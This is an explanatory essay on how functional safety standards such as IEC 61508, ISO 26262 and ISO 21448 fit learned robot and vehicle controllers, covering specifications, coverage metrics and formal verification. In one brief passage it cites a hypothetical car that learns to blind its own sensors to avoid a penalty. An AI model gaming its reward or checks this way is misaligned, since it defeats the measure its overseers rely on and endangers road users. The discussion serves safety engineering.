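# Which assumptions of functional safety standards fail for learned robot controllers

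## What functional safety standards require and what a learned controller is

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job correctly, even when part of that system fails. For example, a press must stop when a worker reaches into it, and a car's electric steering must never turn the wheels on its own. International standards specify how engineers must design such systems and what evidence they need to call a system safe. The oldest of these standards date from the late 1990s, when control systems consisted of relays, circuits and programs that people wrote line by line.

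Some cars and robots now run on learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from the weights of a trained neural network rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The standards' assumptions suited relays and written programs well, but it is not obvious which of them still hold for learned controllers.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety function

Harm here means physical injury or damage to people's health, whether directly or through damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* takes these definitions of hazard and risk from IEC 61511, the standard for process plants. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) defines safety, in a basic guide to its own standard, as freedom from unacceptable risk, which allows some risk to remain.

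Functional safety covers only protection that has to act correctly at the right moment. If an electric motor could overheat, a sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat guards against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it doesn't have to act.

A safety function is a function whose purpose is to reach or keep a safe state. The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. Engineers first carry out a hazard analysis and determine that if the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. They then carry out a risk assessment to determine how dependable this function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and whether workers lift the cover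 many times a day or less than once a month. In this example, the function must meet "SIL 2", a grade explained below. Engineers must specify both the action and its dependability before they design anything. The requirement covers the whole chain from the switch on the cover to the brake.

The ordinary controller that spins the blade at the right speed does not have to meet SIL 2. But if it also carries out the safety function, IEC counts it as a safety-related system, and all the obligations for such systems apply to it. If several safety functions share a system without enough independence between them, the whole system has to meet the strictest grade required for any of them.

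### One parent standard and its descendants

IEC 61508 is the parent functional safety standard. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and has seven parts, of which part 2 deals with hardware and part 3 with software. It is mainly used as a basis for writing narrower standards. The British Standards Institution released a draft third edition of part 1 for comment, titled *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft keeps that aim and leaves each industry to decide which grade a given risk requires.

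Machine builders can choose between two standards. IEC 62061 closely follows its parent standard, IEC 61508, and uses the same safety integrity levels. ISO 13849-1 uses its own scale, called performance levels, and covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts as well as electrical ones. Both require builders to estimate a failure rate for every safety function.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes as the automotive specialisation of IEC 61508. The paper notes that ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers harm that arises without a malfunction.

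### Integrity levels

A safety function's integrity level is the grade of reliability or rigour it needs. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, PL a to PL e, with PL e the strictest. Both scales are based on PFHD, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Recent standards shorten this to PFH and define it as the average frequency of dangerous failures, but use it in the same way. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working. A failure that only halts the machine unnecessarily does not count.

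For safety functions that operate often or continuously, the bands are these:

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL (IEC 61508) | PL (ISO 13849-1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | e (no higher level exists) |

For a function that acts less than once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the SIL depends instead on the probability that the function fails when needed.

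A low calculated probability of dangerous failure is not enough to achieve a performance level (PL). *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook from the German social accident insurers' research institute, says the PL also depends on how the safety function behaves when a fault occurs, how the developers designed the software, what they did about design errors, and whether the system works under the most extreme conditions expected.

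The automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, does not fit into the table. Engineers determine it by rating how severe the injury from each hazardous event would be, how often the car is in a situation where the event matters, and how well the driver or others could still avert the harm. The levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the highest risk, with a grade below A for requirements that ordinary quality management can handle. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the ASIL then sets the degree of rigour, meaning which testing techniques the developers use and which documents they produce. ISO 26262 does contain a target rate for hardware, below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at ASIL D, but that target covers only breakdowns of physical parts, so a steering program developed to ASIL D has no failure rate attached to it.

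### Random and systematic failures

This split exists because there are two kinds of failure. One kind is random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut or a transistor burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but over thousands of similar parts the failures arrive at a fairly steady rate, which manufacturers can publish.

A systematic failure comes from a human mistake, such as a wrong threshold in the specification, a case the programmer forgot, or a sensor the designer put somewhere too hot for it. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, even if the part is replaced with an identical new one. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025) explain in the German handbook *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedure removes the cause. They add that even very good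 failure figures are of little use if the designers have overlooked the basics.

Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic, and the PFHD excludes systematic failures. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating the PFHD for machine controls, lists among its basic assumptions that the calculation covers only random hardware failures and that engineers address the rest by following the other requirements of ISO 13849-1.

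Those other requirements are mostly prescribed methods of work. IEC concedes in its guide that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every way they can fail or to test everything they can do. So the standards require developers to use methods that prevent mistakes, find those that occur, and limit the damage from any that remain. Developers calculate a failure rate for hardware, but for software they follow a disciplined process instead. This approach rests on the belief that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, although nobody measures that risk directly.

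The process is usually drawn as a V, called the V-model. Developers work down the left side, where they specify what the software must do for safety, design its overall structure, design each module, and write the code at the bottom. They then work up the right side, where they test each module against its design, test the assembled software against the overall structure, and finally check the finished software, running on its real hardware, against the specification. At every step they verify the new piece of work against the one it came from. If somebody later changes the code or the specification, the work starts again from that point.

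The required measures depend on the integrity level. A basic set is enough for PL a and PL b. From PL c upwards, further measures apply and become more demanding with each level. Hauke and colleagues use the specification as an example. At PL c, the programmers may write it themselves and have colleagues review it. At PL e, the project manager might write it instead, and someone more independent, such as the person in charge of the hardware, might join the review. Code review is enough at the low levels, while PL d and PL e also call for an analysis of how data and control pass through the program.

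ISO 26262 takes a similar approach but lists more methods. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the edition then in force, including 8 coding guidelines, 10 practices for designing and writing small units of code, and 3 measures of how much code the tests exercise. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL. At the end, the developers assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case lets an assessor trace each hazard to a safety goal, each goal to detailed requirements, and each requirement to the tests the software passed.

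### A worked example: an emergency stop

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Siemens's published reference design for an emergency stop as a benchmark for a humanoid work cell. The design is an excellent example of the classical method. When someone presses the red button, a safety-rated controller detects it and two contactors (heavy electrically operated switches) cut the power to the machine.

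| Part | What it consists of | PFHD by ISO 13849-1 | PFHD by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button with two monitored circuits | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Fail-safe controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The evaluation figure is itself a sum: 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor and its safety communication, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. Electronic parts like these come with a failure rate from the manufacturer. Contactors wear with use, so engineers work from the number of switching cycles after which 10 per cent of specimens have failed dangerously, written B10D. One tenth of a failure per B10D cycles, multiplied by the number of cycles per hour, n, gives the rate

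λ = n / (10 × B10D).

A contactor with a B10D of one million cycles that switches ten times a day has a dangerous failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The formula holds only until the contactor reaches its B10D and has to be replaced.

The dangerous failure rates of the three parts can be added because the parts are in series, so the machine does not stop if the button, the controller or the contactor pair fails dangerously. ISO assumes that every rate stays constant over time. The probability that a part with rate λ survives for a time t is then e^(−λt). If the parts fail independently, the probability that all three survive is the product of three such terms, e^(−(λ₁+λ₂+λ₃)t), which is the same as for a single part with rate λ₁+λ₂+λ₃. If some failures coincide, the sum overstates the danger, so the estimate is conservative.

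The total, about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, is below the 10⁻⁷ limit for PL e. The number alone would fall in the SIL 4 band, but IEC 62061 caps this design's rating at SIL 3. The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running. It was calculated from data on the parts and a model of how they work together, not observed over that time.

The table's last column shows how much the result depends on the model, since the same hardware comes out about 70 per cent worse there. The contactors' figure rises by 5.85 × 10⁻⁹, more than the total does, because the button's figure falls. Either of the two contactors can cut the power, so the stop fails only if both do. With good monitoring, both are very unlikely to fail separately before anyone notices. The remaining risk is that one cause disables both, which engineers express as a fixed share of a single contactor's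 failure rate. The simplified procedure of ISO 13849-1 sets this share at 2 per cent, while the IEC 62061 calculation for this design uses 10 per cent. This fivefold difference almost exactly matches the ratio between the contactors' two figures, 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ and 7.30 × 10⁻⁹.

The difference is reversed for the button, probably because ISO 13849-1 caps the mean time to dangerous failure at 2,500 years for a design of this type. Two per cent of the failure rate corresponding to that cap is 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, very close to the figure in the table. These differences don't change the result, since both totals comfortably meet PL e and SIL 3. But even in the best-understood case, much of the calculated figure is set by convention.

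### What a learned controller is

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights, often millions or billions of them. Its inputs are numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints. The network multiplies them by weights and combines them through many layers to produce other numbers, such as a steering angle. Engineers choose the layout of the network and the way to train it, but a training program sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs score well.

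A trained function that outputs an action is called a policy. At each moment it takes an observation o and returns an action a = π(o; θ), where θ stands for all the weights.

Developers usually find θ in one of two ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, by driving the car or steering the robot's arm remotely, and the training program adjusts θ so that π(o; θ) comes as close as possible to what the person did on seeing o. Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula written by engineers computes a reward r at each step, for instance by adding points for forward speed and deducting them for falling over. Training then adjusts θ to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many developers use imitation learning first and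 then refine the policy with reinforcement learning. Nobody writes the rule that maps a situation to an action in either method.

Learned parts can take over more or less of the control. In the most limited arrangement, only perception is learned, and the rest of the software is programmed. In Salay and Czarnecki's example of pedestrian recognition, a network trained on images detects a person in front of the car, and programmed code determines whether to brake and how hard. The network's output has a plain meaning, "pedestrian, here", which engineers can log and check against the truth.

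An end-to-end policy turns camera images or joint readings into steering commands or motor torques with no such message in between. Its layers may well encode something like "pedestrian", but nobody designed them to, and no programmed rule uses that encoding. Policies that keep a legged robot upright are often of this type, with joint and balance sensors in place of cameras.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written request, such as "put the red part in the tray", directly into robot movements. It typically converts words, images and movements into a common format, small units called tokens, so that a single network can process them all. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) treats these models as a prominent class of robotic foundation models, which are large pretrained systems that engineers can adapt to new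 tasks, and even new robots, with little extra work.

Their survey divides robot control into five levels, from lowest to highest: fixed movements, programs that adjust to sensor readings, networks trained for one task on one machine, foundation models, and generalists that need only an instruction or a demonstration. Most factory safety practice developed around the two lowest levels. Kube and colleagues do not think industry can reach the highest level yet. They rated 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best models met only a fraction of them. A language model made most of the judgements, and experts checked a sample.

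The functional safety requirements for a learned controller depend on its job. It may only do ordinary work, such as sorting parts, with a conventional emergency stop available. Or people's safety may depend on the controller itself, as when a car has to detect a cyclist and brake. In that case, the controller's weights are part of the safety function and must meet all the standards' requirements for one.

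### Seven assumptions

The methods described above work under seven assumptions:

1. The specification is complete. Engineers can write down beforehand everything that the system must do to be safe, and can check the finished system against it.
2. Harm comes only from faults. As long as nothing has broken and nobody has made a mistake in building the system, it does not put people at unacceptable risk.
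3. Analysts can list the hazards in advance.
4. Engineers can demonstrate the failure rate, with evidence strong enough for the level they claim.
5. The machine can reach a safe state without the help of its ordinary controller, usually by losing power.
6. Redundant channels are independent, so that one cause seldom disables them together.
7. The design stays fixed. The system in use is the one that the assessors examined, and any change goes back through the process.

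## Behaviour that can be specified and verified

Most of the standards' software methods depend on a complete specification. A tester has to know the correct output to identify a failure, and a reviewer needs a design to compare the code with. Developers of learned controllers rarely have a complete specification, although they have several things that resemble one.

### Specifications and their substitutes

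A specification is a statement about all inputs. Salay and Czarnecki express it as a pair of conditions. The precondition picks out the inputs that the statement covers, and the postcondition says which outputs are acceptable for them. A function F meets the specification if

for every input I that satisfies the precondition, the pair (I, F(I)) satisfies the postcondition.

The rule for the blade under the hinged cover has the open cover as its precondition and the timely stop as its postcondition. The cover can be open by infinitely many distances, and the rule specifies what must happen at each, including those nobody will test. Strictly, a specification is complete if it permits exactly one output for each input, and partial if it permits more than one for some inputs. A safety specification can be partial, as long as it excludes every dangerous output.

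A training set is a finite list of inputs with the desired outputs. It specifies behaviour only for those inputs, and nothing guarantees that they are typical of what the machine will encounter. Dangerous situations are rare, so the data tends to contain few of them. Training doesn't count as verification either, because a good match with the training set shows only that the training program worked.

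A reward function comes closer to a specification because it scores every situation. But it ranks outcomes without defining which are acceptable, and a policy can offset dangerous behaviour with points earned elsewhere. It may also reward behaviour its designers never intended. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) imagine a car that loses points for driving too close to others. The car could learn to avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its own sensors so that they fail to detect the nearby vehicle.

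A performance target, such as detecting 99.9 per cent of pedestrians, sets an average rate without specifying which pedestrians the car may miss, and developers can only estimate from a sample whether the network meets it. Engineers accept such figures for hardware because parts inevitably break. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failed software test as serious at every ASIL, because developers can remove any error they know about. A trained network usually fails some of its tests, and retraining it to correct one answer can change others.

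### The argument from hazards to code

The V-model supports an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers have completely specified what the software must do for safety.
2. They have verified each design step against the one before it, down to the code.
3. So the code traces back, through the designs and the requirements, to the hazards that it has to control.

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, credit Salay and his co-authors with the first attempt to analyse how machine learning affects the standard. The fullest version is by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), who doubt that behaviour can be specified for any function that has to perceive the human world. They ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, a problem Spanfelner and colleagues had raised in 2012. There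 is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples to define them.

The second premise fails because the V's intermediate designs are missing. Engineers can easily trace a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, but the bottom level consists of millions of weights, and a reviewer has no intermediate design to check them against. Engineers do choose the network's layers, but Salay and colleagues regard these as little more than a general-purpose machine that runs the trained function.

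End-to-end policies make this worse because they have no separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. Researchers may be able to identify parts of a trained network that perform these tasks, but retraining on slightly different data can change those parts arbitrarily, in which case the earlier review no longer applies. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning.

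### How many of the prescribed methods still apply

Salay and Czarnecki also put numbers on the damage. From the 83 software methods in part 6 of ISO 26262, they took those for verification, which means checking a design or code by reading or analysing it, and those for testing, which means running the software. For each type they computed a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here a is the ASIL, and both sums run over all methods m of that type. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies under a given obstacle and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if it only recommends it. For example, with two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, losing a highly recommended one would leave a score of 3/5. The scores barely differed between ASILs, so the published figures are averages over all four.

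| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used, including every test that compares the output with a requirement. If nobody can interpret the implementation, about three quarters of the verification methods cannot be used. Walk-throughs and inspections, for instance, require a person who can follow the logic. Testing is hardly affected, because a tester can run a program without understanding it.

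A network that drives from camera images faces both obstacles at once, so neither row describes it, but the rows still limit its combined score. A method that fails under one obstacle will also fail under both, so at most 0.26 of verification remains, and possibly none. For testing, one obstacle removes 0.48 and the other 0.03. If combining them causes no further loss, between 0.49 and 0.52 remains. The testing score of 0.97 therefore applies only to networks that have a specification.

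The scores measure whether developers can carry out a method, not how many faults it would find. Radlak and colleagues made this criticism of the 2017 analysis, which had concluded that about 70 per cent of the highly recommended methods for single software units were usable directly or after adaptation. The criticism applies equally to the later scores. Fault injection, for example, counts as applicable because engineers can alter a network's weights at random and observe the result, but it is much less clear that random changes resemble the errors that training produces.

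The scores apply only to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which was in force at the time, and to learned components within an otherwise conventional design. Salay and Czarnecki left out end-to-end policies, which fit the standard even less well.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

ISO 26262 also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. The simplest measure is the share of statements the tests run, and a stricter one is the share of branches they take. If no test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement calls for. Coverage can reveal these problems because a programmer wrote each branch to handle a particular case.

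Code coverage says little about how well a neural network has been tested. The program that runs the network multiplies, adds and applies a simple function in layer after layer, whatever the image contains. A single image is therefore enough to run nearly every line in a typical network, but this doesn't show how the network will handle the next image. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement, defined as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that the tests could be improved.

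Later work undermined the use of coverage as a safety measure. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 per cent coverage, and reports that networks still misbehaved in unusual cases even at full coverage. These results probably differ from the digit results because of the choice of threshold and network, and depending on that choice is a weakness in a safety measure.

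Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, directly tested whether higher neuron coverage is linked to finding more faults. They modified two algorithms that generate adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a network err) so that the algorithms also increased neuron coverage. In most of their experiments, they found fewer defects when coverage was higher. The generated inputs also looked less natural, and the networks' answers to them were concentrated on fewer classes.

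*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why earlier studies of these criteria had looked promising. Adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the criteria divide up, so a search designed to find them will succeed whether or not coverage rises. The earlier studies probably found faults because of this kind of search rather than because coverage increased.

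Researchers have since proposed more refined measures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure from 2023, based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, the measure is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still contains both original tests.

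The measure's inventors had tried to prevent such falls by ignoring any test that lowers the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests run first and 100 if they run last. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

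Kim and colleagues describe one alternative that does correlate strongly with the faults found. It measures how many combinations of input features the tests include, without using the neurons. Using it would move the evidence from the code to the data, where ISO/PAS 8800, a newer standard on AI in road vehicles, also places many of its requirements.

### Networks that can be proved correct

Testing checks individual inputs, while formal verification mathematically proves a statement about every input in a region. Most tools for neural networks start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, the range of each neuron's possible outputs. If the final ranges exclude every forbidden output, the proof is complete.

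These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two neurons separately gives a range from −1 to 1. When a range is too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each neuron splits naturally into two cases. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and a good tool has to settle the question after examining very few of them.

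The classic success is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks used to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 weights and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write exact requirements, such as that the network never outputs "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

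Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 186 such queries in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The queries come from ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each. Three tools decided every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query. When researchers first attempted these queries, some took days and some never finished.

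ACAS Xu therefore shows that it is possible to specify and verify properties of some neural networks. The tools proved 139 of the properties, but they found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter. Each counterexample is a situation in which a network breaks a written requirement, so training doesn't guarantee that a network will meet its specification. The ten properties are also an incomplete specification, since they cover only part of the possible situations.

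The same competition included much larger networks, but the properties became weaker as the networks grew:

| Network | Weights | Property to prove | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The drone remains stable | 68 of 80 proved, 12 refuted |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys written rules | 139 of 186 proved, 47 refuted |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The answer stays the same when pixels change slightly | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |
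| Object recognition for indoor robots | 0.5 to 7.4 million | The answer stays the same when the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns very slightly | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The answer stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change | All 18 proved |

Robot policies can be far larger. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, has about 7 billion weights, more than 500,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network and about 50 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Vision-language-action models also use transformers, a type of network that is hard to verify. The designers of the competition's two vision transformers had shrunk them to between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. The overall winner proved 123 of 200 properties for these two networks, while the tool ranked tenth overall reported proofs for all 200.

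The size gap may shrink quickly. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, did most of the work on Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months. But faster tools won't remove the other difficulty, which is deciding what to prove. For ACAS Xu, "another aircraft straight ahead" is a range of numbers, but for a camera, "a pedestrian straight ahead" is an enormous set of images that nobody can describe in terms of pixels. The image properties in the table avoid this problem by requiring only that small changes to one particular picture don't alter the network's answer. A proof covers infinitely many pictures, but they all look nearly identical to the first, so the proof doesn't show that the network will handle the next street scene correctly.

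A partial workaround is to attach a second network that generates the camera image from physical inputs. Researchers did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera, so that the combined network took position and heading as inputs. The tools decided all 60 queries about it, but the proofs apply to the generated images, which may differ from what a real camera records. The drone has a similar limitation, since a small trained network stands in for the physics of its flight.

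Assessors would also need to trust the tools. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require the tools to output proofs that other programs could check.

### Whether the task or the technique is at fault

A defender of learned controllers can argue that the neural network is not the reason the specification is missing. A team that programs a pedestrian detector by hand has no complete definition of a pedestrian either. Nor does anyone have a complete specification of how a human driver behaves, and drivers receive a licence after an examiner has watched them drive for a short time. If the task itself cannot be fully specified, the assumption would still fail if ordinary code replaced the network.

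Salay and colleagues accept much of this. They think some kinds of perception may be impossible to specify by any technique and may even require machine learning, so they would relax the requirement for a complete specification in those cases. That seems right, and it means the assumption also fails for some handwritten software.

But the choice of technique still matters. People can read a handwritten detector's rules, so it belongs in the first row of the scoring table, where half of the verification methods still apply. If it misses a person in a wheelchair, an engineer can look for the rule responsible, change it, and work out which other cases the change affects. With a network, the engineer can add pictures of wheelchairs to the training set and test again, but has no comparable way to predict what else will change.

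Developers also use learning for jobs that they could specify. A car's stopping distance follows from its speed, its brakes and the road surface, yet an end-to-end policy learns braking together with perception, in the same weights. To prevent this, Salay and Czarnecki propose a checkpoint at the start of development, where engineers must program any safety requirement that they can completely specify. They consider "detect obstacles within 10 metres" specifiable, because distance sensors and signal processing can do it without recognising people. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids pedestrians, so it needs to distinguish people from other obstacles only when a collision is unavoidable and it has to choose between two obstacles.

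The comparison with human drivers is weaker support for the defence. Functional safety standards were never meant to certify drivers. For that, society relies on licences, legal liability and long experience of how people fail. Regulators can borrow from that approach, as UN Regulation 157 does with its model of a careful driver, but they then approve the car on a different basis, and this assumption remains unmet.

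### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki's own answer is to require the strongest partial specification that engineers can write, together with requirements for the data. For a pedestrian detector, a partial specification could contain three kinds of statement:

- A sufficient condition: anything with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing upright, is a pedestrian.
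- A necessary condition: a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall.
- An invariance: the answer F(I) must not change when a transformation g changes the image in an irrelevant way, so F(g(I)) = F(I). Examples of g are moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow.

Such statements apply to an unlimited number of images, unlike a training set. Developers can use them to generate more training data, penalise violations during training, check the finished network, and catch implausible outputs while it is running.

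A useless detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies the height rule, because it never reports anyone who is too tall, and every invariance, because its answer never changes. Of the three statements, only the sufficient condition excludes it, but engineers can't check that condition directly. To apply it to an image, they would first need to define a head, a torso and a leg in terms of pixels, which is as hard as defining a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest modelling the body as connected parts. People can interpret such models, but developers still have to train them partly from examples.

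The height rule is not always true, because a child on a parent's shoulders can be higher than 8 feet. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that their conditions hold with high likelihood. If a car used the rule to discard false alarms, it could also discard the detection of a real person.

Partial specifications are more useful for the controller's outputs. Ordinary instruments can measure a robot arm's speed, force and position, and limits on these quantities require no definition of a person. Engineers can specify such limits completely and enforce them with a separate runtime monitor, even if they can't specify what the learned controller should do within them.

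## Harm without a fault and what SOTIF adds

A car can run someone over even when nothing in it has broken and its software works as designed. ISO 26262 leaves such accidents out because of how it defines its basic terms.

### Fault, error, failure and malfunction

ISO 26262 gives separate meanings to four words that are almost interchangeable in everyday speech:

- A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part or a system fail.
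- An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct value.
- A failure is the loss of an intended behaviour because of a fault.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or any other behaviour that departs from what the designers intended.

A cracked joint in a wheel-speed sensor is a fault, the wrong speed it reports is an error, and the loss of anti-lock braking is a failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guide to the series, explains that this sequence repeats at each level of a system, so a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it.

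The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Analysts therefore ask what could happen if each function malfunctioned. For an airbag, one hazard is unintended deployment, and the matching safety goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. Analysts don't ask whether an airbag that deploys as designed could injure a small passenger. The guide excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when it works as intended.

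Airbag makers have other well-established tests for that question, but developers of automated driving had none. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that this gap was recognized during the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. A separate working group took on the problem. Its first document appeared in January 2019, and the full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022.

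### How to classify a network's wrong answer

Suppose a pedestrian detector runs on intact hardware, with the correct weights, and misses a person. Engineers disagree about whether this is a systematic failure or a performance limit, and it may not fit either category well. The classification matters because developers must remove a systematic fault but may leave a performance limit in place if they can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

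Salay and colleagues treat the miss like any other software failure. They accept that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as those in a network's layout, learning algorithm or training set. But they argue that these faults can only produce wrong outputs for some inputs, which is also how most ordinary software fails. They conclude that the failure analysis in ISO 26262 applies to networks too.

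The standard's definitions partly support them. The miss is an error even without a complete specification, because the output differs from the true value. It is also repeatable, because the same image normally produces the same miss. Systematic faults come from design or specification problems, which could include a poor choice of training images.

However, a failure also requires a fault, meaning an abnormal condition, and it is hard to find one in a network whose training went as planned. Counting every miss by a pedestrian detector as a systematic fault would also be impractical, because no detector is free of errors and developers could never finish removing the faults.

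ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) treats insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms as performance limits, and a table in it assigns them to that standard rather than to ISO 26262. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. ISO concedes that such insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they call for different measures. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) likewise classifies an object detector's wrong labels as performance limits. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) instead treats insufficiencies of components as a subject of both standards, and argues that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough.

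The term "performance limit" also fits neural networks imperfectly. It suits a camera that cannot see beyond 100 metres, because engineers can state that limit in advance and design around it. But a network may detect a person in one frame and miss the same person in the next, which leaves engineers with no defect to repair and no limit to specify. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) mixes terms from SOTIF and functional safety, describing an "insufficiency" of the network that, combined with particular data, produces an error it calls a "malfunction".

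ISO's answer seems the most workable, provided that developers classify the cause and not the output, because the output alone doesn't reveal the cause. If a bug in the training program discards every night-time image, the network will miss people at night because of a systematic fault, and ISO 26262 applies. If the developers collected too few night-time images, the network may miss the same people, but the cause is a functional insufficiency.

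Sensors raise the same difficulty. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems between the two standards by root cause, but some remain ambiguous. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both a hardware fault and an environmental condition, and a sensor that loses calibration with age may fall under either standard. A company with separate teams for the two standards therefore has to make sure neither team leaves such cases to the other.

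### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 takes its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". A hazard is therefore a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whether or not anything has malfunctioned.

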